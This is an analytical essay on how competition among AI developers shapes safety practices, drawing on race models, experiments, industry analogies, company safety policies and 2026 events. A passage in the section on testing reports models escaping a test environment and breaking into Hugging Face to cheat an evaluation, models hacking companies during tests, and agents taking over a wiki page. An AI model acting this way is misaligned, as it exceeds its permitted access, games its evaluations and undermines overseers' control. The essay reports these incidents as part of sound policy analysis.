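Competition can increase through more competitors as well as through more enmity between them. In Armstrong's model, extra teams always raise the risk of disaster when capabilities are public. With μ (the importance of skill) at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the same change lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak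 teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

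A firm can have reason to join a race to build AGI even if the winner should expect a loss, as some invented figures show. Suppose a safe AGI is worth $60 billion to whoever builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, and each outcome has a 50% chance. The winner then loses $20 billion on average. If four rivals are going ahead anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $50 billion, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Joining gives the firm a one-in-five chance of winning, which cuts its expected loss to $44 billion.

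The critical number also determines how giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, affects safety. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm puts some of the extra into safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A tax on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few.

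Whether racing lowers safety also depends on the rivals' positions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states will deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. A state that is behind waits until it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or if it is too far behind to have much chance. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind will risk deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong's model implies nearly the opposite, since a close race is the most dangerous kind in that model.

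Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. For example, two states might both choose a weapon with a 5% chance of disaster over a more powerful one with a 40% chance. Research that halves the powerful weapon's risk might persuade them to use it, which would raise the risk they face from 5% to 20%. If they were already using the powerful weapon, the same research would lower the risk from 40% to 20%.

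A higher risk of disaster can discourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable pattern when the risk is low, because the profit from another step forward outweighs the added danger. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader does better to pause and let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, so two pairs of equally competitive firms could face the same technology and behave differently only because one pair expects restraint and the other doesn't. A causal graph with a single arrow from competition to safety would not capture this difference.

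However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which rivals keep racing however large the catastrophe might be. A racer sees little to save by stopping, because the loser forfeits its sovereignty, which looks about as bad as any catastrophe, and the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind loses some profit but keeps the rest as long as there is no disaster, and a leader that pauses makes a disaster less likely. Companies competing for customers seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while states that expect the winner to rule the world are closer to the rivals who risk losing their sovereignty.

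### What a calibrated model adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that three racing labs would take 18 months to go from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

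These labs go too fast for two reasons. Each wants the prize for finishing first, and each counts only its own share of the harm from a catastrophe that its speed makes more likely. Gan calculates that the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaging over the order in which the two reasons are removed. The figure falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

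Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the fall from 75% to 4% does not measure the effect of racing. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour.

The model is more useful for showing what has to be true for a slower race to be safer. Delay helps because safety researchers can use the extra months to make each later system less dangerous, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer. If AI carried the same monthly danger at every stage, training a stronger system added no danger, and safety research advanced at the same monthly rate whatever the labs did, slowing down would only add dangerous months, and racing would be safer. That case is extreme, but anyone who says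 that racing raises risk is assuming that the extra time would be used well.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

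A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Over nine rounds against a rival who always played safe, a player who always played unsafe would expect to keep about 109 points in the 10% group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. Two players who always played safe would get 59 each.

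The researchers preregistered two hypotheses: that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how they played. The data supported neither. Players in the two groups chose unsafe about equally often, even though always choosing unsafe was worth only a quarter as much in the 90% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Its coefficient in a logistic regression was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

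Falling behind, the effect named in the paper's title, was also associated with unsafe play, but less reliably. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded the player's first move. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

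The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as causal. The rival's moves were not randomly assigned. Each was partly a response to the player's earlier moves, so an association between the rival's moves and the player's could reflect the whole history of the game.

A bigger limitation is that competition never varied, since every participant had one rival and raced for the same prize. The experiment suggests how people behave once they are in a race, but it can't show whether the race made them behave less safely. Testing that would require some participants to play without a rival, for a reward that depended only on their own progress. Each setback also hurt only the participant who had it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

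Other researchers have varied the competition itself, in experiments on contests unrelated to AI. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people often take more risks when the winner gets a larger share of the prize or when they have little chance of winning, though the effect depends on the details of the contest. These experiments are better evidence than the AI experiment that competition causes risk-taking, but the participants were people playing for small prizes, not companies with lawyers and safety teams.

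### Scientists racing to publish

The best real-world evidence concerns scientists who rush to publish. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. They deposit the structures in a public database, which scores each one for accuracy on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the data can resolve. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 of these structures to test whether competition made the work worse.

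They could not observe how much competition scientists expected, so they estimated how important each protein looked beforehand. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished work on them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

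Hill and Stein adjusted for measures of complexity, such as a protein's size, in case important proteins are harder to work on, and the result hardly changed. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, about three quarters of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

The study also had a comparison group of publicly funded "structural genomics" teams, whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who had less reason to care about being first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins were harder to work on, it should have fallen as steeply for these teams as for everyone else. It fell less steeply, which is what one would expect if racing caused part of the decline. The comparison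 would mislead only if the publicly funded teams differed in some other way that mattered more for important proteins, for example by choosing the easier ones.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition the researchers believed a project faced. Those who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. A survey is a weaker test than real work, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the difficulty of the proteins explains the result.

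Together, the three pieces of evidence make a good case that a race can cause careful professionals to skip checks. The arrow from competition to testing in the small causal graph represents this effect. But the AI industry, much like Rose's country where everybody smokes, has no obvious comparison group equivalent to the structural genomics teams.

The damage from racing could also be harder to repair in AI. Later teams usually improved the poor protein structures, so most of the lost quality came back. The main cost was doing the work twice, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein's central estimate for the total since 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. A developer can likewise patch a chatbot that gives bad answers, but can't undo a catastrophe. The protein evidence also doesn't show whether scientists would have hurried as much if a mistake could have killed people.

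### Inspectors who want to keep their customers

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and a driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates. The effect of each extra competitor shrank as the number of competitors grew, but was still positive up to the sixth.

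Competition between garages increased leniency more for cars built before 1996 than for newer cars. The state tests the older cars at the tailpipe, and a mechanic can cheat that test by making a temporary adjustment or by testing a different car. Newer cars have an onboard computer that reports faults, which makes their results harder to manipulate. This difference is hard to explain by cars being cleaner in places with many garages.

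New garages, which had few customers to lose and a poor chance of surviving, were the most lenient when they faced competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. The price of a test was fixed, so garages could not win customers by charging less. Instead they offered illegal leniency, which customers valued more.

Credit ratings follow the same logic, because the company that issues a bond pays for its rating and wants a high one. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose and became less accurate when a third large agency entered the market. As a result, investors knew less about what they were buying.

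Manufacturers, like inspectors, can cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the required standards. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by both a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

In all these markets, the person who pays wants less safety or accuracy than the rules require, and someone else bears the harm. Parts of the AI market look similar. A customer who wants help with a borderline request may prefer a model that refuses less often, and the victims of misuse are usually not customers. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor with many rivals has the same reason to be lenient as a garage in New York. Adding auditors would then be a poor remedy unless someone other than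 the developer chose which one to use.

It's less clear that the size of the effect carries over. A garage risks losing a loyal repair customer, and a regulator can't watch thousands of garages at once. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a government could watch them much more closely.

### When competition makes companies more careful

Competition can improve safety when customers want it. Bennett and colleagues mention research in which firms that faced more competition kept better inventories, delivered on time or achieved better medical outcomes, because customers could leave if they didn't. The findings on service quality are mixed, but they show that competition doesn't always lower standards.

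Whether the threat of losing customers outweighs the pressure to hurry depends on the amounts involved. Suppose, for illustration, that another month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious fault by 5 percentage points, and that a fault would cost the developer $500 million in damages. The testing would then save $25 million on average. A developer with no rivals would lose $20 million in sales from the delay, so it would do the testing.

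With a rival in the market, the delay costs $60 million, because some customers leave for good. But a fault now also drives customers away. If a fault would cost the developer $200 million in lost business on top of the damages, testing saves $35 million, so the developer releases early, although it would have tested without a rival. If the lost business would be $1 billion, testing saves $75 million, and the developer still tests. Competition can also make the developer more careful. If the damages were only $300 million, the developer would skip the test without a rival, but would test if a fault could lose it $1 billion of business to a rival.

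Liability can also change whether a developer tests. If the fault would do $2 billion of harm and the courts made the developer pay for all of it, testing would save the developer at least $100 million, so it would test with or without a rival. This is one reason to act on the mediator instead of trying to make the race less intense.

Reputation encourages safety only if customers notice a fault and know whose it was, and liability does so only if victims can prove who harmed them and the developer can afford to pay. These conditions often hold when a coding tool deletes a client's files, but they mostly fail for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns, and customers couldn't punish a developer by switching to a competitor if humans had lost control of AI. As with Keeley's banks, a company also has less to protect if competition has already reduced its expected future profits.

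### Different hazards, different arrows

These findings make it hard to defend a single causal arrow from competition to "AI risk". The evidence is strongest that competition leads to hurried testing. The protein study is backed by a comparison group and a randomised survey, and subprime lenders' looser lending standards before 2008 are consistent with this. The evidence is also fairly strong that competition makes outside checks more lenient. Competition could plausibly increase or reduce faults that paying customers notice quickly.

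Racing's effect on the theft of model weights is even harder to judge. Competition gives a developer more reason to guard its weights but less time and money to do so, and the evidence on garages and proteins doesn't show which effect is stronger.

These studies also don't show how large the effects on AI would be. A drop of 0.7 standard deviations in the quality of a protein structure can't be converted into a probability of losing control of an AI system. An assessor who estimates the size of the effect is still guessing, though the guess that competition shortens testing has much better support than the guess that it triples accidents.

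Better evidence would come from comparing how long a company tests a model when a rival's launch is imminent with how long the same company tests a similar model when no rival launch is expected. This evidence would be about AI itself, but the comparison would be imperfect because a company might also save its simplest updates for busy periods.

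## AI developers' safety commitments under competition

The leading AI companies publish safety policies, and some describe what the company will do if a competitor takes fewer precautions. These policies, and what the companies did when things went wrong in 2026, are the closest thing to direct evidence of how the race affects safety, because no developer has shown how long it would have tested a model without rivals.

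### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a Preparedness Framework, under which it would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

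The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no medium level. OpenAI promises instead that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also added a clause about rivals. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

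- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this.

OpenAI would find the first condition hard to check, because it would have to know how far its safeguards' failures overlap with a rival's. Suppose the rival's model blocks 50% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's blocks 95%. If every trick that gets past OpenAI's safeguards also gets past the rival's, someone who tries both models succeeds half the time, and OpenAI could relax its safeguards to block only 60% of attempts without raising that rate. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, that person's chance of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5%, and it rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% when OpenAI relaxes.

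The third condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but OpenAI could still set them just above that level. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

A careless rival could also affect an OpenAI release without any announcement. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to these routine judgements.

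Other developers have written similar exceptions into their safety policies. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

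A clause about rivals doesn't change any safeguards until a company uses it. It shows that the company expects competition to matter, but this is weaker evidence of competition's effect on safeguards than the company dropping one.

OpenAI did drop one requirement in the same update, which was to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Competition could have made a shorter list of tests more attractive, but a decision to concentrate on the deadliest risks explains the change just as well.

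### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and no longer commits the company to pausing alone. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that can greatly speed up research protect their model weights at roughly the fourth level of a security scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, but does not promise to reach that level.

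Anthropic explained the change as a response to a "collective action problem", since the total risk depends on all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Fear of such a situation is enough to create race dynamics, even before it arises.

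An executive made the same argument more bluntly to *TIME*, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Companies rarely name competition as the reason for weakening a promise, so this is unusually direct evidence. But it comes from an interested party, since a developer that wants to drop an expensive commitment would rather blame its rivals than its own priorities.

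Anthropic's appendix on competitors describes what the company would do under different competitive conditions. It covers "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic had or would soon have such a model, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its competitors could make a strong case of this kind, Anthropic would also delay, if necessary, to match their precautions. Neither commitment requires it to delay when a close competitor is careless about safety.

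The difference between these cases is Anthropic's own estimate of how competition affects its commitments. In the earlier notation, it compares do(no close rival) with do(close, careless rival). But the estimate is a statement of intent, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it was in the lead.

Competition doesn't fully explain why Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Anthropic also replaced its fixed lists of controls for future safety levels with a requirement for arguments that a model is safe, because it had found the lists too rigid. That change seems to reflect experience. The lack of regulation mattered too, since a law binding every developer would have removed most of the reason to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic might have kept the commitment if there had been no competition or if such a law had existed.

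Government pressure is another possible cause, but the Trump administration's crackdown on Anthropic, which Nolan (2026) covers in *The week that changed AI*, came in June, too late to explain a decision made in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought *The Wall Street Journal* was oversimplifying, but not wrong, when it blamed competitive pressure.

The new policy is stricter in other respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which leaves the decision to managers who face the competition.

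### Testing, safeguards and disclosure

There is little evidence on testing time. In April 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. OpenAI said it changed its tests because new methods let it improve models with less training. It was therefore releasing models more often, it said, and needed automated tests that could keep up, with deeper investigations from time to time. But competition also gives a company a reason to release often, so these facts fit both explanations.

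In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It had just finished one round three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. An assessor who counted only how often a company tests would record this as a reduction in testing, though it may have improved the tests.

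A later change is easier to read as a loosening. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal model weights, from the threats its security standard covered. The company called the revision minor and did not mention competitors.

Safeguards inside the companies failed visibly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test and that Anthropic had run its models without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI said missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents but didn't identify which.

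Developers also have a reason unrelated to competition for switching off some safeguards. A model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test however skilled it is, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions that almost never refuse. This doesn't explain the missing monitoring, because developers can monitor a model without making it refuse. Monitoring does take money and computing power, which a company in a hurry may prefer to use elsewhere.

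OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models.

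In August OpenAI also announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the company's framework had committed it to pausing at that level. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

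New evidence can explain why OpenAI became more careful, but weaker competition can't, because nothing suggests that the race had eased between July and August. Competition may still have delayed the safeguards until then. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have feared losing ground to a rival, or simply thought the warnings were wrong.

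Disclosure has also improved in some ways and fallen short in others. Early in 2026 Anthropic began publishing reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, because its tests could no longer easily rule out dangerous abilities. In May legal pressure led OpenAI (2026) to publish a framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Yet in September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki page. A company might keep such an incident quiet to protect its sales, but the failure could also come from embarrassment or a muddled reporting process.

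### Why comparing developers is not enough

The effect of competition on safety commitments is hard to measure by comparing companies, because all the leading developers face the race. Geoffrey Rose described the same problem in an imaginary country where everyone smokes, so comparing its residents would not reveal that smoking causes lung cancer.

Suppose three developers would each test a new model for 12 weeks if they had no rivals, but competition cuts about 8 weeks from each one's testing. Because they are managed differently, they test for 3, 4 and 5 weeks. A researcher who compares them finds a two-week range, correctly attributes it to management, and wrongly concludes that competition hardly matters.

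Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem, but it makes the effect of competition hard to isolate, because the models' abilities, the law and the record of accidents also changed between 2023 and 2026. During this period, Anthropic removed a safeguard, its commitment to pause, while OpenAI added new monitoring.

### Developers that compete on safety

Some developers take safety measures despite competition. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Acting during training made sense because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights, and users can remove many safeguards from a downloaded model.

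The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and still released a model that was much better at hacking than the previous one. This is evidence against the idea that a race always makes developers drop all precautions. It is weaker evidence that a developer will give up abilities its customers would pay for, since few ordinary customers need help with cyberattacks.

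Rivals can also copy each other's precautions. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy similarly commits it to make a significant effort to match any significantly better protection a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could put it in place at similar or lower cost. That effort would not necessarily include delaying a model.

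Developers copy a precaution when outsiders can see it and it isn't too burdensome. A long delay is easy to see but burdensome, and outsiders can't detect weak monitoring inside a company until something escapes.

### Is there a race at all?

Some scholars object to the word "race". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. Such talk could encourage developers and states to cut corners and treat one another as enemies, even if nobody had been racing. They recommended describing AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

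In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race could help to create one. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement about China in 2026.

This objection is strongest for states. The money involved makes the rivalry between companies plain. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that the leading developers will have to outpace competitors to earn it back. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Still, a company can compete fiercely for customers without believing that the first to reach superintelligence will win everything.

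Whether talk of a race makes it worse depends on the choice developers face. Say that a developer's payoff is 10 if it and its only rival both slow down, 8 if it races while the rival slows, 4 if both race, and 0 if it slows alone. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability p, it should slow down too when

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A speech that lowers a developer's estimate of p from 70% to 60% is then enough to start a race, and a credible reassurance could stop one.

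If the payoff for racing against a slower rival rises from 8 to 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both developers would prefer that both slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position that way. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a law or an agreement that punishes cheating, because kinder language would leave them the same.

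Altman's decision to match Anthropic shows that reassurance can lead a developer to accept outside evaluation. It doesn't show that reassurance can lead a developer to slow down, which requires giving up far more. Analysts can reasonably speak of race dynamics where they can identify what someone expects to lose, but they should avoid implying that every participant wants the same thing.

### Measuring the race

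An assessor who treats competition as an upstream cause needs a way to tell when it has become fiercer. Several measures are possible:

| Measure | Possible sign of a fiercer race | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Months by which the second-best model trails the best | A smaller gap | Companies may have stronger models that they have not released |
| Days between one leading release and a rival's next | Fewer days | Faster research also brings releases closer together |
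| What staff privately expect to lose if a rival is first | A larger loss | Staff may exaggerate to justify their work |
| Days from the end of training to release | Fewer days | Automated tests may do the same work in less time |
| Share of computing power spent on monitoring | A smaller share | Monitoring may have become more efficient |

To calculate the gap in months, an analyst finds when the leader first reached the second-best model's current score. If the leader reached it in June and the rival in September, the rival is three months behind. Using several tests would help, because a developer can train a model to do well on one of them.

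The race models disagree about whether close races are the riskiest, so a small gap between developers doesn't always mean more danger. The pressure on a developer also depends on how large it believes the gap is. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is a month behind will feel the pressure of a one-month gap.

The last two rows of the table measure possible effects of competition. An index that combined all five rows would make it impossible to test whether competition shortens testing, because short testing would already count as competition. It would be better to measure competitive pressure with the first three rows and then check whether the last two change with it. Regulators could require the companies to report the dates and budgets needed for this, ideally with an auditor to check when training really ended.

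### Acting on the race itself

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Basu, it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. In December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

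The accord acts on mediators such as testing and monitoring, which it may protect from competitive pressure. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and Basu summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Because all six companies signed, none should lose much ground to the others by complying. However, developers outside the accord, such as Moonshot, aren't bound by it, and auditors hired by the companies may be as lenient as New York's garages. Mills reports that some people already distrust the evaluators because of their close ties to the industry.

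An agreement on the pace of AI development would address competition more directly, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

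On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. The consumers want triple damages and a court order against the conduct.

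The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The suit may fail for lack of an agreement, since companies can respond to each other's speeches without making a deal. Even so, the suit gives companies a reason not to discuss a slowdown or even ask whether they are allowed to.

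The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question that autumn opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing the details of a security flaw, which hardly restrains trade, from agreeing on when to release a model, which might. An American exemption would also have no force in Europe, where, Constantin notes, the companies have nobody to ask.

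Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* likens Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps cheap generic drugs off the market. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has answered that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies.

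The worry is reasonable whatever the companies' motives. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of sales for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. A law could exempt small developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. But an exempt developer might release a dangerous model without safeguards, which could give leading developers grounds to relax their own safeguards under a clause like OpenAI's.

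## A worked example of ranking with and without an upstream cause

A board that believes the AI race worsens several hazards must still decide whether to spend its money on addressing the race or the hazards themselves. The example below ranks four hazards, first without the race and then with it. The numbers are invented to show the method and are not estimates.

The hazards are a serious accident, serious misuse of a model, theft of a model's weights, and an extreme concentration of power in one company or state. Each can happen at most once in the next five years, and each would do one unit of harm. Racing is intense with probability 0.7 and otherwise mild, and its level stays the same throughout.

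### The flat list

| Hazard | Probability if racing is intense | Probability if racing is mild | Weighted average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.082 | 2 |
| Misuse | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.102 | 1 |
| Theft of weights | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.071 | 3 |
| Concentration of power | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.056 | 4 |
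| Total | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.311 | |

A flat list contains only the last two columns. The total of 0.311 is both the expected number of catastrophes and the expected harm, because each catastrophe does one unit of harm.

According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. A board that followed this advice with $100 million would spend about $33 million on misuse, $26 million on accidents, $23 million on theft, $18 million on concentration of power and nothing on race dynamics.

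### What the race contributes

Suppose the two probability columns show what would happen if someone set the level of racing, and not merely what is observed at each level. If racing were certain to be mild, the table would change as follows:

| Hazard | Now | Racing certain to be mild | Harm due to intense racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.082 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| Misuse | 0.102 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
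| Theft of weights | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| Concentration of power | 0.056 | 0.07 | −0.014 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.22 | 0.091 |

Intense racing therefore accounts for 0.091 units, or 29% of the total. This percentage is an attributable fraction, like the ones epidemiologists calculate for poverty. Racing ranks second by how much harm would disappear without it, behind misuse and ahead of accidents.

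But racing can't go into the first table as a fifth row, because its 0.091 is already counted in the rows for accidents, misuse and theft. Adding it would raise the total to 0.402, which overstates the expected harm by 29%.

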